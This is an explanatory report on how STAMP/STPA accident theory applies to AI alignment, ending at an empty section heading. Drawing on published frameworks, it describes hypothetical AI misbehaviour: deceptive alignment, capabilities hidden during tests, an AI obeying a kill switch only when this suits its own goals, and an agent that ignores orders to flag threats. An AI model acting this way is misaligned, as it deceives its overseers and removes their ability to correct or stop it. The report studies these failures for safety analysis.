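# Flawed process models in STAMP and the unsolved science of AI alignment

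## How STAMP explains accidents and what is unknown about AI models

STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began work on it around 2000, after she came to think that the usual methods of safety engineering were doing little to prevent accidents in systems full of software. The theory treats safety as a control problem. A controller acts on a process to keep it within limits, and accidents result from inadequate control.

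AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and to stay within the limits people set for them. The science is unfinished, largely because developers do not know in any detail what goes on inside the models they train. In STAMP's terms, developers could be described as controllers who know too little about the models they control.

### Safety as a control problem

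Older theories mostly explain an accident as a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank explosion. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the working pressure bursts the tank, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers who think this way strengthen the weakest link or put a barrier behind it, which works well enough for metal tanks.

One problem with explaining an accident as a chain of events is that the investigator chooses where the chain starts. Leveson's 2004 article *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* discusses the 1984 Bhopal disaster, a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in India. An investigator could start the chain with a maintenance worker who washed a pipe without first inserting a disc. But the company had already eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff, and a similar leak had happened the year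 before. Leveson judges that another mistake would have triggered the disaster if that one had not.

The other problem is that chains usually consist of failures, and a system can cause harm while everything in it works. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often conflate. Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. The two can also conflict, since a stronger tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, which does more damage.

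In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact. Two sound aircraft with competent crews can still collide. The analyst first identifies the losses to avoid, then the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Each hazard is then turned into a safety constraint that rules it out. For example, if the hazard is aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart.

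Several parties usually share the job of enforcing the constraint. Leveson arranges them in a hierarchy in which each level limits what the level below may do. In a regulated industry, the legislature sits at the top, followed by regulators, company management, project managers and operators, with the machinery at the bottom. Higher levels send down orders, standards and budgets, and receive reports, audits and measurements from below. A party in the middle is both a controller and controlled by others. In an airliner, for example, the automation works the brakes, and the flight crew supervises the automation. Delays also matter, because a standard can take years to write or change, and the technology may have changed by then.

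A controller and the process below it are connected in a loop. The controller takes a control action, the process responds, and the controller receives feedback about the result. Its next action depends on its process model, which is its set of beliefs about the controlled process, and on its control algorithm, which is the rule or judgement that turns those beliefs into actions. The controller may be a regulator, a pilot or a few lines of code, and for code a "belief" is just a stored value.

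In a STAMP diagram, a line from air traffic control to a flight crew means only that air traffic control has a way to instruct the crew. STAMP does not assume that the crew will obey. Some constraints can be enforced without a controller, for example by a fence or a mechanical interlock.

### Four ways for a control action to be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Its central step is to identify when each control action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four forms of unsafe control action and illustrate them with the autobrake, which automatically brakes an airliner's wheels on landing.

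| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a control action that safety requires | The crew has armed the autobrake, but it does not brake during the landing roll |
| The controller gives a control action that creates a hazard | The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off |
| The controller gives the control action too early, too late or in the wrong order | The autobrake starts to brake too long after touchdown |
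| The controller stops the control action too soon or keeps it up too long | The autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, belongs to the second category. The handbook calls the four categories provably complete, though the border between the last two depends on how engineers have designed the commands. Releasing the brakes early counts as stopping too soon if braking is one continuous command, but as a "stop" command given too early if the autobrake sends separate "start" and "stop" commands. The analysis covers the mistake under both designs.

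Every entry in the table names a situation, because braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The entry should describe the actual situation, so an analyst should write that the autobrake brakes during take-off, not that it brakes because it wrongly registers a landing. That error is a possible cause of the unsafe action, and the analyst looks for causes afterwards. Possible causes include a false process model, bad rules, broken equipment and commands that never arrive.

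### An accident with no broken part

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999. It reached Mars on 3 December and turned its antenna away from Earth for the descent, as planned, but nobody heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the Mars programme for NASA, investigated the loss. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces it to the software that shut down the descent engines.

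The craft had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the thrust might tip the craft over. According to JPL's reconstruction, the software read each sensor a hundred times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the craft still hung from its parachute, and the movement produced a brief false signal in the sensors. In tests the signal lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always give two positive readings. The software stored the result as a touchdown, and no code cleared it.

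At 40 metres the radar altitude reading enabled the engine cut-off. The software first checked the sensors and found them healthy, because the false signal had already ended. But the stored value was still "touchdown", so the engines stopped. The craft would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 20 metres per second.

In STAMP's terms, the flight software was the controller and the descent was the controlled process. The safety constraint was that the craft must not hit the surface with more than a certain force. Shutting down the engines was a necessary control action, but the software did it too early because its process model wrongly indicated that the craft had landed.

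Leveson uses the case to show that an accident can happen without a failed component, because the legs produced the noise that engineers expected and the software did what its requirements specified. JPL's account complicates this a little. A system-level requirement did forbid any use of the sensor data until the craft was near the ground, but engineers left it out of the software specification, and even the original did not mention false signals from the legs. The board wrote that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". Whether the software was faulty therefore depends on which document it is judged against. Leveson's practical point still holds, because more reliable parts would not have helped, and a second computer running the same program would have cut the engines at the same moment.

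The board had no data from the descent, so it called the cause probable, though it thought there was little doubt about it.

Something similar had happened one level up. After JPL lost another Mars spacecraft that September, it assigned more than 50 of its experts to work out how the landing could go wrong. According to JPL, their analysis listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the team had no concerns after the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described how it had designed and tested the software. The team had asked the right question, but the feedback it received left it with a false belief about the software.

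### Numbers that nobody wrote

The engineers of Mars Polar Lander lacked a fact about their software, but sometimes the science itself is missing. Leveson gives the example of high-pressure steam engines, which spread in the first half of the nineteenth century and whose boilers often exploded. Engineers quickly learned a good deal about thermodynamics and the strength of materials, but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or what corrosion did to it. The safety devices they added did not work because nobody fully understood what went on inside the boiler. That understanding came well after the middle of the century, and according to Leveson's earlier article it led to procedures that rapidly reduced the accident rate.

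The boiler-makers had at least chosen every plate and rivet, but the developers of a language model choose much less of what they build. A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in a text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Most of the computation is multiplication and addition, and the numbers the program multiplies by are called weights. A large AI model has many billions of them.

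Engineers write the program that does the arithmetic, but they do not write the weights. These start out as random numbers, and training changes them. The training program takes a passage of real text and has the AI model predict the next word. If the AI model gave the true next word a probability *p*, the error on that word, called the loss, is −log *p*. With natural logarithms that comes to about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2 and about 0.2 when *p* is 0.8, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Calculus then yields, for every weight *w*, the rate at which the loss *L* would rise if that weight were slightly larger. The program moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

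*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that engineers choose to set the step size. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and the AI model becomes good at continuing whatever a user gives it. Later rounds of training use examples of good answers, or scores for the AI model's own answers, instead of raw text, and adjust the weights in much the same way.

Developers choose the training text, the scoring and the overall layout of the AI model. The training procedure then sets the weights, and no one decides what any particular weight is for.

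The lander's investigators could open the flight code and find six variables with names such as "Indicator State". They could follow the false signal through them and identify the missing line, which engineers had by then added to the software for the next Mars lander. The developers of an AI model can also print out every weight and record every intermediate number while the program runs, but these numbers have no names. If an AI model has an equivalent of the touchdown indicator, it may be spread over a great many weights that also serve other purposes. Developers can read every number and still not know what the AI model will do with a request that nobody has tried.

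An AI model's internals are its weights and the activity they produce while the model runs. Interpretability researchers try to explain the model's behaviour from these internals, so far with partial success.

This ignorance matters for alignment because training scores only an AI model's outputs. Two quite different sets of weights can earn the same score on the training examples and behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a model answers accurately whenever its graders can check. Whatever in its weights produces those accurate answers may or may not also operate when nobody can check, and the score is the same either way.

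An AI developer resembles a controller in STAMP. It takes control actions, such as starting a training run or withdrawing a product, gets feedback from tests and use, and acts on beliefs about an AI model whose workings it cannot determine by inspection. The comparison with Mars Polar Lander is imperfect because the flight software held one definite false value, whereas AI developers often know that they do not understand their models. Is the missing science of alignment a case of a controller with an inadequate process model? If so, what should developers do differently, and must they understand an AI model's internals before they can control it safely?

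## What a process model contains and how it goes wrong

Whether AI developers hold an inadequate process model depends on what such a model has to contain. Leveson explains this in her book, in a list of conditions for controlling any process and a short section on process models.

### Four conditions for control

To control a process, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson matches each of these conditions to a way accidents happen. A thermostat that switches a heater on and off is a simple example of a controller.

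| Condition | In a thermostat | How accidents happen when it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature to maintain | Nobody has identified the hazard or given the controller the safety constraint |
| Action | The switch for the heater | The controller cannot keep the process within the constraint, or several controllers fail to coordinate |
| Observability | The thermometer | Feedback is missing or poor, so the controller cannot keep its beliefs up to date |
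| Model | The stored temperature and the rules that go with it | The controller's beliefs do not match the process, or do not match those of another controller |

In STAMP the goal is the set of safety constraints.

The model condition, which is supported by a theorem, requires more than good measurements. According to Leveson, a controller must know the current state of the process and be able to estimate how each possible action would change it. A thermometer reading alone doesn't show how a room will respond to the heater. Her examples of accidents caused by a false model include that of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Its captain had every reason to want the car-deck doors closed and could have stayed in port, but he left the mooring thinking they were shut.

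### From thermostats to air traffic control

A process model, whether in a program or in someone's head, contains the required relations among the system's variables, the current values of those variables, and the ways the process can change from one state to another. For a thermostat, the required relation is that the room should be as warm as the setting. The current state might be 18 °C with the heater off, and the relevant change is that the room warms up while the heater runs. If the setting is 20 °C, the thermostat turns the heater on, tracks the rising temperature through the thermometer, and turns the heater off at 20 °C.

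Leveson puts air traffic control at the other extreme. The required relations include the minimum distance between aircraft, and the current state covers the position, height, speed and course of every aircraft in the sector. The controller also has to judge how each aircraft will respond to an instruction and how quickly.

Managers need process models too, though the process they control is an organisation. In Leveson's example, the manager of an oil refinery may need to know how well the staff have maintained the safety equipment, how well trained they are, whether they follow the safety rules, and whether those rules work. The head of the oil company knows much less about any one refinery but needs a view of safety across all of them.

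Controllers at every level rely on measurements, which can be wrong. TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision, calculates the distance to another aircraft from the round-trip time of a radio message, so a timing error makes the believed position wrong. Measurements can also be out of date. An actuator may respond late to a command, the process may change slowly, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals, so a controller has to allow for delays that it often cannot observe directly. Leveson cites a basic principle of system theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

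Leveson asks that a process model be complete enough for the controller to use it without violating a safety constraint. She does not ask for absolute completeness, which no process model has.

### Errors about state, errors about dynamics and missing variables

Some notation helps to separate the ways in which a process model can be wrong. Let *x* be the true state of the process and *f* its true dynamics, so that an action *u* leads to a new state *x*′:

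*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*)

The controller works with a believed state *x̂* and believed dynamics *f̂*. Its control algorithm, *π*, chooses an action on that basis:

*u* = *π*(*x̂*, *f̂*)

Let *H* be the set of hazardous states, together with any state from which the controller can no longer avoid one. The safe actions in state *x* are then those that keep the process out of *H*:

*S*(*x*) = { *u* : *f*(*x*, *u*) ∉ *H* }

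An action is unsafe if it lies outside *S*(*x*). Doing nothing counts as an action, so the definition covers an autobrake that fails to brake. *S*(*x*) depends on the true state and the true dynamics, and a controller's sincere belief that an action is safe makes no difference to it. The controller can only calculate its own version of the set:

*Ŝ*(*x̂*) = { *u* : *f̂*(*x̂*, *u*) ∉ *H* }

If *x̂* = *x* and *f̂* = *f*, the two sets are identical, and a controller that always picks from *Ŝ* acts safely. Otherwise it may pick an action that belongs to *Ŝ* but not to *S*.

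If *x̂* differs from *x*, the controller has made an error about state. For example, a thermostat in direct sunlight may register 22 °C in a 12 °C room and leave the heater off.

If *f̂* differs from *f*, the controller's model of the dynamics is wrong. Suppose the thermostat's rules are written as if heating stops when the heater switches off, but the radiators stay hot for another half hour. The thermostat reads the temperature correctly but switches the heater off too late, so the room overheats.

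A missing variable is a part of *x* that *x̂* cannot represent. On a freezing night, for example, a house's boiler may or may not be leaking carbon monoxide. The thermostat represents only temperature, so it has the same *x̂* and does the same thing in both cases. If the people inside need heat when the air is clean but would die if a leaking boiler kept running, no action is safe in both cases, so no control algorithm that relies on this *x̂* can be either. A better thermometer would not help, because the temperature reading is already correct.

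This report uses these three headings to separate problems with different remedies. Neither Leveson's book nor the STPA handbook groups errors this way, though the handbook comes fairly close. In it, Leveson and Thomas list current states and dynamic behaviour separately among the beliefs analysts should examine. A footnote adds that the settings of a PID controller, a common industrial device that corrects for the size, accumulation and rate of change of an error, amount to beliefs about dynamics. With the wrong settings, the process can become unstable even if every reading is right. The handbook also briefly mentions a controller that ignores correct feedback because it has no process model in which to use it.

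A controller can also be wrong about *H*, for instance if someone has set the thermostat to 35 °C. Leveson's article treats an unidentified hazard as a failure of the goal condition, so it is not one of the three errors. The distinction is not entirely clear, because her book includes the required relations among variables in the process model.

### An autobrake that registers a stop too early

The handbook shows how to trace an unsafe control action back to a false belief. The analyst asks what the controller would have to believe to take that action, and then how that belief could arise. In one worked example, the crew has armed the autobrake, but it does not brake during the landing roll.

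The autobrake may withhold braking because its process model wrongly indicates that the aircraft has already stopped. The unit that contains the autobrake also has an anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes when the wheels skid. During these pulses, the wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. The autobrake's program then treats the aircraft as stationary and withholds braking while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

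In the notation above, *x* is an aircraft at high speed and *x̂* is an aircraft at rest. Braking is the only action in *S*(*x*), but the autobrake does not brake. The dynamics in its model are correct, since a stationary aircraft needs no more braking. The sensor is also working, because a locked wheel has a speed of zero however fast the aircraft is moving. Leveson and Thomas describe such a signal as correct but misleading.

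So the autobrake makes an error about state. An analyst could also describe the error as a missing variable if the program uses one number for both wheel speed and aircraft speed, because it then cannot represent a moving aircraft with locked wheels. The two descriptions suggest different repairs. An analyst who sees only a false reading might have the program ignore very short drops to zero. The repair for a missing variable is to store the aircraft's speed separately and take it from another instrument, such as the inertial reference unit that the handbook already lists as a source for detecting skids.

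The autobrake would also withhold braking if it registered that the aircraft was still in the air. This can happen when the touchdown signal does not arrive. The handbook's possible reasons include wheels that slide over a wet runway without spinning up, a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal, and a crosswind landing that makes the landing gear switches give conflicting signals. The handbook also lists a broken sensor, but the other reasons involve no failure.

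Such errors have caused accidents. The handbook describes a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Without the reversers, the power drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. The automation's process model was wrong about the aircraft's state, and the pilots' model was wrong about its dynamics, meaning how it would respond to their commands.

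### Four causes of a flawed process model

Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a process model may not match reality. One is that the controller receives incorrect feedback, such as the false touchdown signal that shut down the engines of Mars Polar Lander.

A controller may also receive correct feedback and misinterpret or ignore it, as the autobrake does with the wheel speed. According to Leveson, on the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, one onboard system sent an error message, and the attitude control software read it as flight data and issued an unsafe command to the engine nozzles. Feedback can also go unused because the controller is busy or switched off. Leveson and Thomas note that pilots can restart TCAS in the air, but it then starts with values that suit an aircraft on the ground.

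The third cause is feedback that arrives late, out of order or not at all, like the touchdown signal on a wet runway. This is especially dangerous if the controller fills the gap with a default value, because the default can then be mistaken for real feedback.

Finally, the designers may not have included the necessary feedback. Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, the crew had been looking for a navigation point that was behind them, but Leveson reports that the cockpit displays left out points behind the aircraft. Flight software can have the same problem if it commands a control surface to move and records the movement as done without a sensor to confirm it.

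A smaller case in the handbook shows why it matters to find the right cause. At the University of Graz, the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the real aircraft used the same parts without trouble. When a real aircraft brakes to a halt, its nose dips slightly, and pilots can feel it. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder than they needed to. Adding the missing feedback to the software was a better remedy than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

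For this reason Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to stop at the phrase "flawed process model", because no one can tell from it what to fix. Likewise, saying that AI developers have a flawed process model is useful only if the analyst also identifies what they believe or do not know, and why.

All four causes concern information that a controller receives, or should receive, while operating. But Leveson's book also mentions process models that were wrong from the beginning, because designers built them that way or operators were poorly trained. Errors about dynamics often begin this way, since a control program usually gets its rules about how the process responds from the people who wrote it. The next step is therefore to examine what those people believe.

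### What developers believe about the thing they build

At the end of her section on process models, Leveson briefly discusses developers, who use models of both the system they are designing and the development process. They may be wrong about the behaviour that safety requires, about "the physical laws controlling the system", or about how the development process works.

People who develop software are often wrong about what it should do. Programmers may understand the requirements differently from the engineers who set them, or everyone may share an understanding that is out of date. Leveson gives the example of pacemakers, whose designers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, the original safety analysis no longer applied.

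She gives no example of developers who were wrong about physical laws, but nineteenth-century boiler-makers would fit. In the notation above, their *f̂* was wrong or incomplete.

STAMP can apply to AI developers because this passage treats development as a process that people control using their own process models, and accepts missing scientific knowledge as one way those models can fail. If a company misjudges how training will change an AI model, its mistake resembles an error about physical laws.

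The passage is a thin foundation, though, because it is only a few sentences long and Leveson wrote it with aircraft, spacecraft and conventional software in mind. It also refers to incorrect models, while AI developers more often have incomplete ones. Her later classification of accident causes does include process models that are "inconsistent, incomplete, or incorrect". She considers incompleteness the most common problem, typically because a model does not define what to do in every state the process can reach. By her standard, developers need to understand an AI model only well enough to keep it within its safety constraints.

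### The loss of a Milstar satellite

Leveson gives an example of only the last kind of error in the passage, a false belief about the development process. In that example, a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage lifted off from Cape Canaveral on 30 April 1999 carrying Milstar, a military communications satellite. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million. The satellite was supposed to reach a circular orbit at 22,300 miles but ended up in a useless one between 549 and 3,347 miles.

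The cause was a wrong constant in a data file called the load tape. One of the Centaur's programs measured how fast the craft was rolling and filtered the measurement so that the craft would not react to fuel sloshing in the satellite's tanks. The filter took its constants from the load tape, where an engineer had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. With that value, the filter reduced every measured roll rate to zero or nearly zero.

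The steering program therefore had a false value for the craft's state. It registered no roll while the Centaur rocked back and forth, and its commands made the rocking worse. The small thrusters used almost 85 per cent of their fuel steadying the craft after the first engine burn, and ran out after the second. According to Leveson, both programs behaved as their instructions and data specified.

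Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the main contractor. A memo gave the correct constants on paper and named an electronic file that held them, but the file had disappeared by the time an engineer assembled the load tape more than a year later. He started from a different file and typed in five filter constants by hand. Several checks followed, which gave engineers more chances to catch the mistake.

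| Who checked | What they checked | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer responsible for the constants | A printout of the load tape against the memo | The two documents wrote numbers in different formats |
| Lockheed Martin's quality assurance staff | The sign-off report | They only verified that it had the right signatures |
| Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory | The flight software | It used a file made from the correct design values |
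| Analex, an independent contractor, in Denver | The flight software | It used default constants |
| Analex in Cleveland | The design of the filter | The design was correct |

Analex in Denver also compared the number before and after a change of format. The wrong value matched the wrong value.

Leveson concludes that nobody tested the software with the real load tape because everyone thought someone else was doing it. Of the three errors, this was an error about state. The process was the testing programme, and its true state was "not tested". The engineer who read the printout did not know that a colleague had typed in the numbers or that no simulation would use them, and Leveson thinks he may have checked it less carefully as a result.

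Her own account suggests that this was only part of the explanation. The simulation laboratory and Analex in Denver used substitute values because they wrongly believed they could not test the real ones properly. The laboratory had originally been able to run the real constants, but its staff had lost track of this when the company reorganised. Analex thought its simulation would not exercise the filter enough to be informative. After the accident, each found that a test with the real values would have exposed the error. A clearer division of responsibilities might not have corrected these false beliefs about what the test equipment could do.

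A week before the launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll rates were much lower than they had expected. They contacted their colleagues in Denver by voicemail and email, and the two sides agreed that the change must come from the new load tape, which they knew had different filter values. They were right about the source, but they assumed that the new values were correct. On launch day another engineer ran a sensor check, but its program also used default constants, so it found nothing wrong.

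Correcting the tape would have saved this launch, but Leveson argues that it would not have prevented the next accident, because people would still have held the beliefs that let the error through. Quality assurance had rated the constants as low risk because they had caused no trouble on earlier launches. Her analysis relies on the accident board's report, which does not explain all of the reasons, and she says that her suggestion that people were complacent about software testing is speculation.

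Unlike the boiler-makers, the Milstar engineers lacked only information that their own organisations could have given them. The correct constant was in a memo, and the equipment to find the mistake already existed.

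## AI developers as the controllers of a trained model

Leveson could identify the people who held false beliefs about the Milstar load tape. To do the same for an AI model, an analyst first has to determine who controls it, what those people can do to it and how they learn the results.

### The AI as controller and as controlled process

An AI model can be either the controller or the controlled process in a control loop. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems, counts algorithms among the possible controllers, and engineers who use STPA on machine learning more often treat the AI as the controller. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for example, examines automatic emergency braking in cars, including a version that learned when to brake by trial and error. The braking program is the controller, the car is the controlled process, and the process model is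 the program's estimate of the car's speed and the road ahead. If the program registers an empty road while a pedestrian is crossing, the flaw is in the AI's process model. *RL-STPA* (2026) also treats the AI as the controller and adapts the steps of STPA to controllers that get their rules from training.

Alignment involves another control loop, in which the developers are the controller and the AI model is the controlled process. One accident can involve both loops. Suppose engineers release a braking program, believing that it recognises pedestrians in any light, and it fails to detect one at night. The program's process model omitted the pedestrian, and the engineers' process model overstated what the program could detect. A better camera might have corrected the first error, but the engineers needed to test the program in the dark to discover the second.

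*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* itself gives a reason to look beyond the braking loop. When learned software fails, the root cause may lie in its architecture, training or data collection, and engineers cannot fully detect or understand such causes just by observing failures in operation.

### Who controls an AI model

Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from the controller's responsibilities. For instance, an aircraft's brake unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect when the aircraft is skidding, which requires feedback such as the wheel speeds.

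The same procedure gives a rough map of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models. The map groups staff by what they control, much as the handbook treats two or three pilots as one flight crew. Real companies divide the work in different ways, and one person may belong to more than one group. "Rewards" are scores for an AI model's answers that guide the later rounds of training. A "system prompt" is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text.

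| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What it must believe correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Choose data, rewards and practice tasks; start, stop or repeat a training run | Loss and reward figures, checks on the data and tasks, tests of intermediate versions | What the rewards really favour, and how training on them will change the AI model's behaviour |
| Release decision-makers | Release the AI model, limit it to certain users, delay it or withhold it | Tests before release, reports from the training team, outside reviews | What the AI model can do, how it will behave in use, and how well the safeguards work |
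| Operations team | Change the system prompt, add filters, restrict access, shut the AI model down or withdraw it | Logs, automated monitoring, complaints, incident reports | What the AI model is doing now, whether the safeguards are running, and how the AI model will respond to a change |

Only the training team changes the weights. It has to predict what a training run will do, so its main danger is errors about dynamics. The release decision-makers receive a finished AI model and mainly need to know what it is like, so errors about state matter more to them. The operations team may be wrong about state, such as when it believes a filter is running that isn't, or about dynamics, such as when it misjudges how the AI model will react to a new instruction.

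The people who decide on release also depend on what others tell them. If the training team knows that a reward favours flattery and does not pass this on, the decision-makers will have a false belief about the model. The Milstar engineers had a similar problem with their memo.

Published documents only partly describe how AI developers control their models. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed the controls at a generic frontier developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. Their sources included the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and legislation. Their control structure had 21 entries, and they found about 50 points where the public description was incomplete or inconsistent.

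The documents were fairly detailed about enforcement, such as access controls, monitoring and code review. They were much thinner on who sets and updates the policies behind it. For four control actions, Carlucci and colleagues found no named controller, no feedback and no process model:

- keeping the access policy up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting an AI system;
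- reporting incidents.

The documents also named a controller who could widen deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but none who could narrow it.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it. But a process model in STAMP always belongs to a particular controller, so if outsiders cannot tell who has the authority to pause an AI model, they cannot ask what that person believes about it or what evidence would lead them to pause it.

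Carlucci and colleagues also identify two ways in which the operations team's beliefs could go out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their agents' work after a session has ended, so a warning may arrive after colleagues have accepted the code. And when a company replaces an AI model, the monitoring may still be calibrated to the old one. They inferred both problems from the structure of the controls and had no operational data on whether either occurs in practice.

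### A table of causes for loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to describe AI developers' and operators' mistaken beliefs in STAMP's terms. Five researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce wrote it to give people a common structure for discussing loss of control and to help those who run AI systems find its possible causes.

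Barrett and colleagues describe a control loop with four parts. A human controller, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, supervises a controlled process that contains an AI. An actuator carries out the controller's commands, and a sensor returns information about the process. For each part, they asked how an advanced AI in the controlled process could cause trouble there.

They put the answers in a table. Each row lists a phase in the AI system's life, a hazard (left general as "System safety constraint X not met"), a control action, how that action goes wrong, the type of cause, the scenario, and the characteristics of AI behind it. In one row, the control action is a kill switch, and the controller does not use it or lets the AI run for too long. The AI's goals differ from those its designer intended and the controller assumes, and it complies with commands only when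 they do not interfere with its own goals. The characteristics behind this include agency, which here means acting independently of the controller, and situational awareness, an AI's grasp of its own circumstances.

An analyst of a particular system first maps its control loops, then uses the table's rows as prompts when looking for the causes of an unsafe control action. Readers can also work from right to left, starting with a characteristic of AI and ending with the hazard. Barrett and colleagues expect this direction to be more useful to people who work on regulation. They call the table preliminary and do not claim it is exhaustive.

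In their account, a human controller's process model can be inaccurate or incomplete about the process, about how the process responds to control actions, or about the accuracy of the feedback. This list covers errors about state and dynamics and adds mistaken beliefs about the sensor. They then describe six scenarios in which the process model is at fault.

| Scenario | What the controller believes | What is true | Why the controller does not notice |
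|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified objective | Training optimised the AI for the intended objective | The reward measured something else | Tests do not distinguish the two objectives |
| Different learned objective | The AI pursues the intended objective | Training produced an AI that pursues another one | The AI's behaviour in tests looks aligned |
| Deceptive alignment | Tests before release have verified that the AI is aligned | The AI behaves well during tests and pursues other objectives when detection is unlikely | The AI conceals its objectives from the tests |
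| Capability underestimated | The safeguards are strong enough for this AI | The AI can do more than the safeguards allow for | New abilities have emerged, or the AI hid them during tests |
| Capability overestimated | The AI can do the job | The job is beyond it | No reason given |
| Unnoticed distribution shift | Conditions in use match those in training | Conditions have changed, and the AI handles the new ones badly | Monitoring does not detect the change |

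In the alignment literature, outer misalignment means that the objective was wrongly specified, and inner misalignment means that the model learned a different objective from the one specified. Suppose a developer wants truthful answers. If graders reward whatever sounds convincing to them, the reward is wrong. If they reward only true answers, the reward is right for every question they ask, but the model may still learn to say what graders would accept. Such a model would differ from a truthful one only on questions where the graders would be mistaken. In either case the developer believes it has trained a truthful model, but the remedies differ.

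In five of the six scenarios, the false belief lasts because a test or a monitoring system did not reveal the truth. Leveson and Thomas would want the analyst to explain why. When conditions change unnoticed, the necessary feedback is missing. In deceptive alignment, the feedback accurately records what the AI did in the test, but it misleads anyone who assumes that the AI behaves the same way elsewhere. The autobrake had the same problem when a wheel locked and its speed really was zero, except that the AI's behavior in the test is intended to mislead.

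Some causes in the framework are unrelated to what controllers believe. Controllers may know they should take an AI system offline but leave it running because their business depends on it. They may also respond too slowly because the AI acts much faster than they do. Barrett and colleagues classify both as defects of the control algorithm, and a better process model would not fix the first or fully fix the second.

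### Unintended goals on both sides of the loop

Barrett and colleagues list unintended goals as a fault in the controlled process, the AI, as well as something the controller fails to understand. The AI may pursue only some of the goals its designers intended, rank them in the wrong order or pursue entirely different ones. In each case it ignores commands that do not fit its own goals.

In their tables, Barrett and colleagues do not separate faults of the controlled process from flawed process models. They describe an AI having goals of its own as a fault of the controlled process in the text, but classify it as "Controller process model failure" in the tables. In a worked example, a national intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor private chats and flag plans for bomb attacks. During development, the agent was made to place a high value on privacy, so it does not flag some conversations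 when flagging them would identify the participants, and it misses important threats. Barrett and colleagues label this case as both inadequate operation of the process and a flawed process model.

The case is listed twice because an unintended goal can lead to both types of accident that Leveson and Thomas distinguish. In the first, a controller gives an unsafe control action. For example, the agency's staff may leave the agent running because they do not know how it weighs privacy. In the second, the process does not properly carry out a safe control action. The staff may find out how the agent weighs privacy and order it to flag every threat, but the agent may not comply.

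But the two labels imply different repairs. If the staff learn about the privacy goal, they can stop relying on the agent and screen the chats another way. Their next control action is then safe, but the agent would still miss the same threats. If they never learn about the goal and a routine update happens to remove it, their belief that the agent flags every threat becomes true without anyone correcting it. A false belief is a mismatch between a controller and a process, and a change to either can remove it. Calling misaligned goals a process-model flaw describes only the controller's side. Alignment researchers want to know an AI model's goals, but they also want to give it the right ones.

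These look like separate problems to the staff who operate the agent, because they receive it with its goals already in place. But its developers produced those goals through their own control actions.

Barrett and colleagues leave out the developers' role. Their detailed analysis covers one simple control loop during the operating phase. It excludes management and regulators above the controller, AI tools that help the controller, interactions between AI agents, and people who try to subvert control. They say they have not fully addressed AI systems that modify their own training. Among the possible sensors, they consider interpretability and tests for deception more appropriate to the development phase. They state that their work takes the existence of the AI systems as given and does not attempt to address concerns such as alignment.

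These limits are reasonable for a guide to operating an AI system, but they mean the framework cannot settle whether alignment is a process-model problem. It attributes the first two scenarios in its list to what happened in training, yet the controller in its loop did not train the AI. The controller can only change the instructions, add safeguards, replace the AI or shut it down.

### The development loop

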